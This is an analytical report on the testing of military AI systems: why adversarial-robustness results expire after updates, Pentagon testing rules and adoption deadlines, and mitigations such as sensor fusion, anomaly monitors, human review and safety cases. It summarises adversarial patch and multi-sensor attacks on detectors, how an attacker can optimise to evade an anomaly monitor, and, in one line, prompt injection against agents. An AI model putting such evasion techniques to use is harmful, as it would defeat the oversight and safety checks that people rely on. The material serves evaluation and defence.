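A test result applies to one version of a system, used in certain conditions against certain attacks. Once the system is in service, developers retrain its models, commanders move it to new places and enemies learn what works against it. Testers then have to repeat their work on a system that people already depend on. The Pentagon's rules require retesting, but its new adoption deadlines and staff cuts leave less time and fewer people for it.

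### What makes a test result expire

The share of ordinary inputs that an attacker can turn into errors depends on the trained model, the mix of inputs it receives and the changes the attacker can make. A test estimates that share for one combination of the three, so the estimate may be wrong if any of them changes.

| What changes | Why an old result may no longer hold | Does the operator know? |
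|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | The parameters are different | Yes |
| A supplier updates its model | The parameters are different | Only if the supplier reports it |
| The system gets a new sensor | The model receives patterns in more or less detail | Yes |
| The force moves to a new theatre | Backgrounds and vehicles differ from those in the test | Yes |
| The force changes its tactics | Distances, angles or alarm thresholds differ | Usually |
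| The enemy watches the system work | The enemy can drop methods that fail and keep those that work | Often not |

Even a camera upgrade can make an old attack work again. A lens with twice the focal length shows the same detail from twice as far away, so a patch that stopped working above 30 metres might work up to about 60. Flying lower has a similar effect, as the decal simulation showed, so a test at 60 metres would be a poor guide for a unit that later flies at 25 metres.

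A test result can also become outdated when the operator has changed nothing. An enemy who sees which trucks the drones strike and which they miss is learning how the model classifies them. If the enemy then captures a drone and copies the model's parameters, a clean result from a black-box test no longer covers the threat, because the test only simulated attackers without access to those parameters.

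### How one update can require 800 tests

Suppose testers have 400 attack cases for a drone's vehicle detector: 20 patterns, each in 20 conditions. The current version fails 20 of the cases. The developers retrain the model to fix those failures, and the testers rerun only those 20 cases. The new version passes 18, so failures seem to have fallen from 20 to 2.

But retraining may have changed every parameter, including those the model uses in the other 380 cases. If the new version fails in 5% of those, it has 19 new failures and 21 in total, one more than before. Testers can't reliably predict which cases the update affected. DoD's manual on operational testing of AI warns that even repeated training on the same data can produce different models. Testing a random sample of the 380 would save time, but if the new version passed all 60 cases in a sample, it could still fail in up to about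 17 of the 380, at 95% confidence.

Rerunning all 400 cases isn't enough either, because the 20 patterns were optimised for the old version. They are transfer attacks when used on the new one, and these are usually weaker. The new version may therefore look safer only because nobody has yet designed an attack for it, as happened with the retrained Go programs. The testers should also optimise 20 patterns for the new version, which adds another 400 cases.

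A computer could quickly run a hypothetical set of 800 digital test cases. Flying them at ten a day would take 80 days, and a developer who updates the model every month would have released two more versions by then. Testers can run most cases in simulation and check a sample in flight, but simulated results don't always carry over to real scenes. There seems to be no public study of how a real update changed a military model's resistance to attack.

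### What the American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that select their own targets and semi-autonomous ones that engage targets an operator has selected, but not unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the previous version used "ensure" and calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, because no test can ensure that a model will resist every attack.

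After a weapon's first operational test, any change must go through "appropriate" testing to check that critical safety features still work. If the change affects how the weapon moves between operating states, for example from searching to attacking, the whole system may need a new operational test. Retraining a detector could change which inputs it fails on without affecting those states, so how thoroughly testers recheck it depends largely on what the Pentagon's operational test office considers appropriate. The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the weapon using new data. That makes frequent changes easier, and each change needs testing.

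Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. That list covers most of the changes in the table above, but the directive doesn't define "substantially". The deputy defence secretary can waive the approval in urgent cases, but the waiver clause doesn't cover the testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

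This text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No new version appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one.

The December 2024 text of DoD's manual says that tests of how well a system survives enemy action must include evasion and data poisoning. Testing must keep pace with the model's development and continue in service. Each programme manager must decide which events after fielding will trigger new tests, so the triggers can differ between systems. Testers must keep some test data that the developers never see, because developers could otherwise tune a model to pass. This collection is supposed to grow over time, but testers can add an enemy's new method only after they learn of it.

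The manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't cover the language models that the Pentagon now has to adopt fastest. A 2025 DoD guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems also recommends continuous testing, as well as certifying systems for particular tasks. A certificate for a narrow task makes it easier to tell when a system has moved beyond what testers checked.

### Deadlines for adoption

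The Pentagon's *AI Acceleration Strategy* of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of release. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by law. The board can't waive the operational testing that Congress has written into law, but it could presumably waive parts of Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual, which are the Pentagon's own rules.

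NSPM-11 orders national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The January strategy requires the deployment of new models within 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry attribute this deadline to NSPM-11. The memorandum's public text does not contain it, though the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

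The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, by which time the 30-day rule was almost nine months old. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That seems a fair description of the order of events, although the memorandum contains no instruction to skip tests.

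### The case for speed

The White House argues that bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of military AI and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, while competitors kept developing the technology. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force similarly rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A new Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to deal with a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*.

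Delay can also be dangerous when the old model has a known weakness. Suppose an enemy's new paint makes a detector miss 40 of every 100 trucks, and an update would reduce that to 10. If 100 trucks pass each day and a full retest takes 80 days, waiting means missing 2,400 more trucks. The update might have a hidden flaw that lets the enemy conceal every truck, but fielding it at once still leads to fewer expected misses unless the chance that the enemy exploits such a flaw for all 80 days is above one in three. The calculation would be very different for a flaw that could make a weapon strike friendly troops or civilians, because a single error could be far worse than a missed truck.

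Testing contributes to delays. Pentagon programmes have named problems found during tests as one cause, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). But most of those problems would exist without the tests, and finding them earlier would save more time than not looking for them. GAO suggests that testers could help shape a weapon's development instead of reacting to it afterwards, and the Pentagon calls modernising its tests a crucial part of faster delivery.

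### Has evaluation kept up?

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon hasn't built up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May 2026, it increased the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. If each supplier released six models a year and each evaluation took 30 days, evaluators would receive 48 models a year and be working on about four at any one time.

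Kane and Chaudhry also criticise NSPM-11 for not naming an office responsible for making sure AI is reliable, and for not directing any money to the work. The memorandum specifies who must write the test methods, with the director of the National Security Agency in charge of the Pentagon's part, but not who will carry out the tests. They add that rushed evaluation could defeat its own purpose, because operators will learn not to trust a model if nobody knows how it fails, and may stop using it.

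The operational test office lost nearly 100 civilian posts after a May 2025 order from the defence secretary, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office was responsible for overseeing 173 programmes that year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

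Oversight is especially limited for programmes that use a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but that its list included only 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

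These figures cover all weapons, not just those with AI. But a staff shortage may affect AI systems more than most, because developers can change them often and Directive 3000.09 gives the office a large role in deciding how to retest them.

The office that coordinates the Pentagon's work on responsible AI is also understaffed. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises another GAO audit, which found that only 3 of the office's 10 posts were filled in February 2026. By April, the Pentagon had completed 35 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, or 55%, against a target of 76% for the end of fiscal 2025. The number of completed tasks is a weak measure of safety, because a finished policy document doesn't show that a system works in the field.

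There is strong evidence that the Pentagon is short of evaluators, but no public evidence that the shortage has allowed an enemy to deceive a fielded system. However, an untested weakness could easily go unnoticed.

### What evaluators can't inspect

Testers also need access to the model. Under DoD's manual, test organisations should seek contracts that give them the training data, the model's design and its trained parameters. Their access depends on each contract, and these provisions don't apply to generative AI. Officials at several agencies, including the Pentagon, told GAO that intellectual property rights and early, continuous testing were among the challenges of buying AI.

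Without the parameters, testers are limited to black-box attacks and can't use most formal verification tools.

Testers who don't have a copy of the model's parameters can't easily check whether the supplier has changed the model since the last test. If they had a copy, they could calculate a short digital fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one value. Instead, they can only send the model the same inputs again and compare its answers. If an update changes the answers to 1 in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 random test inputs have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. Under NSPM-11, agencies must use contracts or other means to stop suppliers from materially changing a model without the government's knowledge and approval. This should make unannounced updates less common, but the government still needs a way to detect violations.

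Suppliers have good reasons to protect their models' parameters, which are trade secrets. Every extra copy also gives an enemy another chance to steal the model and design white-box attacks on it. Testers could avoid making copies by working on the supplier's premises, but they can't take classified images to a site that isn't cleared to hold them. The supplier may also not be allowed to see the images on which its model failed, which makes the failures harder to fix.

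Cleared staff from both sides could instead meet in a secure government facility. But the operational test office has lost some of its secure workspace since 2025, and GAO found that the loss made it harder for staff to oversee work involving classified information.

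## What limits the damage when testing is incomplete?

To limit the damage from attacks that testers missed, armed forces can add sensors, watch for failures, have people check results and restrict what a system may do. These measures are based on the assumption that some attacks will still work, even if adversarial training, certification or secrecy has made them harder. An enemy can get around each of these measures, and each has drawbacks.

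### A second sensor

A pattern that fools a camera won't necessarily fool a radar, which responds to an object's shape and material rather than its colour. Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that a printed patch would not fool an imaging radar or a system that intercepts the target's communications. Sensor fusion combines evidence from these different sensors into one judgement.

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of vehicles. If their misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they always miss the same vehicles, both still miss 10%. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each sensor has a miss rate of *m* and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

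P(both miss) = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent misses.

The result also depends on how the system combines the reports. The table assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that each sensor raises a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes.

| Rule | Vehicles missed | Missed if an attack always fools the camera | False alarms in empty scenes |
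|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Camera and radar, either can report | 1% | 10% | 9.8% |
| Camera and radar, both must agree | 19% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 2.8% | 19% | 0.7% |

If both sensors must agree, an attacker can hide a vehicle by fooling just one of them. Accepting a detection from either sensor gives the best protection against hiding, but it nearly doubles false alarms and makes the system easier to fool with decoys.

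Many modern systems use neural networks that learn how to combine the data, so nobody chooses the rule explicitly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five such models on recorded street scenes. In one model, strong motion blur in the camera images cut the mean average precision from 47% to 35%. In a separate test, deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 57.5% to 55.9%.

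The model resisted the radar attack largely because the radar had little influence on its output. Zhou and colleagues explain that fusion detectors commonly look for objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match those objects. If the camera misses a vehicle, such a system may discard the radar echo that would have revealed it. Adding a radar to a drone therefore doesn't guarantee that the drone can detect a vehicle by radar alone.

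### Attacks on several sensors at once

Few researchers have attacked systems that fuse data from several sensors. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving vehicles and found only seven that targeted fusion. Even fewer attacked several sensors together. But such attacks are possible with physical objects. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 attack in which 3D-printed objects evaded every camera-lidar fusion detector tested, and a 2024 study that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar.

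*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated a newer attack by inserting a computer-generated pedestrian into recorded street scenes, 5 to 15 metres ahead of a car. It tested two detectors, one that used only the camera and one that combined camera and lidar. The last column of the table shows how often both would miss the pedestrian if their misses were independent.

| Version of the pedestrian | Camera detector missed | Fusion detector missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
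|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Changed at random | 14% | 35% | 14% | 5% |
| Optimised against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% | 18% |
| Optimised against the fusion detector | 15% | 87% | 14% | 13% |
| Optimised against both | 68% | 96% | 64% | 65% |

The camera detector and the fusion detector seemed to miss ordinary pedestrians independently. When the researchers changed the pedestrian at random, the fusion detector also missed almost every version that the camera detector missed. An attack designed against one detector left the other mostly working, so a second detector helps against an enemy who doesn't know about it. When the attacker optimised against both, each detector missed most of the pedestrians, and having a second detector no longer helped much.

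These figures come from a demanding test. The attacker could query each detector 400 times per scene, and the detectors were not really separate sensors because both used the camera. Li and colleagues did not build a physical object.

Drones often carry both an ordinary and a thermal camera. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, designed a single patch to fool both. In drone images of vehicles, it made detectors miss or mislabel 64–82% of the targets, compared with 2–11% for a random patch. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, the rate was 54–59%. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, *CDUPatch* (2025), an earlier design with the same aim, reached 58–70% on the drone images. *MEC-Patch* reports no field trial, but one patch can affect both cameras because both record the same surface. Fooling a radar as well would probably require changing the vehicle's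 shape or adding reflectors.

### The Uber crash

Classifiers can also fail together without an attack. In March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues, who analysed the official accident report, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly. The camera detected her only two seconds before the impact. A majority vote would therefore have failed, because the case was unusual for more than one classifier.

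In the last 5.6 seconds, the system changed its label for the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, the car's tracker, the software that links detections over time, treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it kept less than a second of history on average. Whenever the label was "other", the system treated her as stationary. By the time it classified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

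Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military systems likewise keep a running model of nearby objects and match each new detection to it, whatever its label. An enemy might defeat a tracker like Uber's original one without hiding a vehicle, by making the vehicle's label repeatedly change. But a longer memory may also keep a decoy in the system for longer.

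A force with only a camera can get some of the benefits of sensor fusion by running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image. Zhang and colleagues think a patch is extremely unlikely to work at every scale, and that disagreement between the results could prompt a person to check the image. They don't report testing this, and an attacker can optimise a pattern for a range of sizes.

### Noticing an attack

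Software can check whether an input looks like the training data. A common method summarises each input as a list of numbers, measures its distance to the nearest training example and raises an alarm if the distance is too large. This may catch a bomber covered in tyres, but it may also raise an alarm at ordinary changes, such as the first snow of winter.

Such a monitor can take up much of analysts' time with false alarms. Suppose a force collects 100,000 images a day and an enemy has manipulated ten of them. A monitor that flags 90% of the manipulated images and 1% of the others produces nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Analysts would have to check more than 100 flagged images for each manipulated one they found.

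An attacker who knows about the monitor can include it in the optimisation. The attacker then looks for the input that minimises

(detector's confidence) + α × (distance from familiar examples)

where α sets how much weight the attacker gives to looking normal. Li and colleagues did something similar using a collection of 71,073 real pedestrians. Their attack fooled both detectors 64% of the time with this requirement and 80% without it, so looking normal cost the attacker 16 percentage points. The attackers chose the distance measure themselves, however, and a defender's monitor might use a different one. RAND's tests on speech pointed the same way, since crude changes were easy to detect but optimised ones were not.

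An attack that hides a vehicle raises no alert, so analysts may have to check images that the software has marked empty. If 20 such images a day contain a hidden vehicle and analysts check a random 1% of all images marked empty, they have an 18% chance each day of finding at least one vehicle, and the first find takes about five and a half days on average. Checking 5% would cut that to about a day and a half but take five times as much work.

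### The comparison with electronic warfare

During the Second World War, the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's radios and radars. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it mattered most to quickly recognise when the enemy had beaten a device, withdraw it and replace it. They expect both sides' AI systems to fail in a future war, probably often, and the side that reacts faster to gain the advantage.

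| Step | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable; depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts |
| Develop a software fix or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Send out the software update | Hours |
| Train people to work differently | Weeks |

Suppose a force takes 60 days to notice an attack and 10 more to develop a fix. Halving the time to notice would shorten the period of danger by 30 days, while halving the development time would shorten it by 5. When an attack is hidden, spending on spot checks may therefore help more than spending on faster programming.

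The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because a model that misses a truck, unlike jamming, gives the operator no sign that anything is wrong. RAND's estimates also include no separate time for retesting, which could take longer than writing the fix. In the meantime, the force can withdraw the fooled model only if it can still do the job without the model.

Waltzman and Szayna propose adding machine-learning specialists to computer emergency response teams and letting people report weaknesses confidentially. One unit's discovery could then protect others using the same model, although secrecy rules would limit how widely a military team could share it. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first such team within weeks of the Morris worm spreading across the internet in November 1988. Another worm a year later showed that these teams were not coordinating internationally, which led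 to a global forum for them in 1990.

### When can a person catch the error?

A person can catch an error if the system shows them the relevant image, the mistake is visible to people, and they have time to look. Alhajjar argues that people who work alongside an AI system can recognise an attack and correct the system's behaviour. This is plausible when the attack uses a decoy that looks wrong up close, or when a striped truck appears on a drone's video feed.

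Human review does little to reveal hidden vehicles, and it helps even less when reviewers must check many targets quickly. Maven reportedly helped to produce roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. One person reviewing them for 24 hours without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people could have spent about 14 minutes on each. Automation also tends to reduce the number of people available. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American unit in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

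Reviewers may also defer to the machine, a tendency called automation bias. Kahn and colleagues tested this on 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received sometimes-wrong advice, presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education, taken from the 9,000 participants in an earlier experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

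In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. Looking only at wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the others 18.2%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials, so a human check can also remove much of the benefit of a good system.

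Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. This difference is sensible if the description is true, but if a force exaggerates how well it has tested a model, operators may become less likely to catch the errors that the tests missed. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate, so operators may be least alert when attacks are rare.

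The results are encouraging, but tired officers in a war may respond differently from cadets answering a survey. The experiment also did not test whether people notice a target that the system fails to flag, which is the error a hiding attack causes.

People can also fall for the same deception as a machine. Waltzman and Szayna tell a story, based on a real event, in which a vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire and American tank crews shoot at their own side. The tanks in the real event had no such system. Waltzman and Szayna recommend giving operators a manual override and a continuous view of what a system is doing, and requiring them to interact with it regularly so that they don't become complacent.

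### Restricting what the system may do

Narrowing a system's mission gives an enemy fewer situations in which to attack it. A force might use a vehicle detector only in areas with no friendly vehicles, or let a drone steer itself only after a person has chosen the target. The first rule prevents an attack from turning the weapon on friendly vehicles, and the second prevents a decoy from attracting the drone during its search. Neither stops the enemy from hiding a vehicle. Both rules also limit what the system can do, and commanders under pressure may go beyond them if the system has worked well so far.

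A safe fallback mode is the behavior a system switches to when it can't trust its inputs. Zhou and colleagues recommend that a vehicle estimate the reliability of each sensor, check whether the sensors agree and rely less on one that seems to have failed. If too little reliable information remains, a supply truck could stop or a drone could hand control to its operator. But an enemy may try to trigger the fallback deliberately. If every truck stops for a strange object beside the road, the enemy can easily block a convoy, and stopping during an ambush is dangerous. Designers therefore have to choose the fallback for each mission and test whether an enemy can trigger it.

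Restricting what a model's output can trigger reduces the harm from errors but not how often they occur. Suppose an enemy can make a model label a friendly vehicle as hostile in 5% of attempts. If the label only sends a drone for another look, 100 attempts waste about five flights. If the label alone can start an attack, the same 100 attempts could cause about five strikes on friendly vehicles. Taking a second look adds a delay, which matters most against fast targets such as incoming missiles.

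The same principle applies to language-model agents, which can do less harm with an injected instruction if they can't send orders.

### Writing down what remains

Before using a system, a force can write a safety argument, which engineers in fields such as nuclear power call a safety case. In it, the force sets out what it believes about the system's safety, the evidence for that belief and the conditions under which the belief holds. The table gives an invented example for a drone that finds trucks.

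| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In daylight and below 60 metres, the drone misses fewer than 1 in 100 trucks carrying the tested patterns |
| Evidence | Testers flew 300 independent runs, using 20 printed patterns, without a miss |
| Attacks not tested | Whole-vehicle paint; patches for both ordinary and heat cameras; attacks by someone with the model's parameters |
| Protection | Analysts check 1% of "empty" images; the drone can't strike without an operator's approval |
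| Accepted risk | An enemy could hide trucks for about a week before anyone notices; a named commander accepts this for reconnaissance but not for guarding a base |
| When the argument expires | The developer updates the model, the unit changes the camera or flies higher, or the enemy captures a drone |

The third row may be the most useful to a commander because it lists what the unit should watch for. The argument also connects the test results to the restrictions. If nobody has tested the drone at night, the force can ban night flights, test it at night or have someone openly accept the risk.

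A safety argument doesn't make the model more reliable, and it can't list attacks nobody has imagined. The people writing it may also start from the decision to use the system and look for evidence to justify that decision, especially if they have only 30 days to adopt a new model. An independent reviewer can reduce that danger by looking for claims that the tests don't support. The reviewer needs access to the test data and enough authority to delay the system's use.
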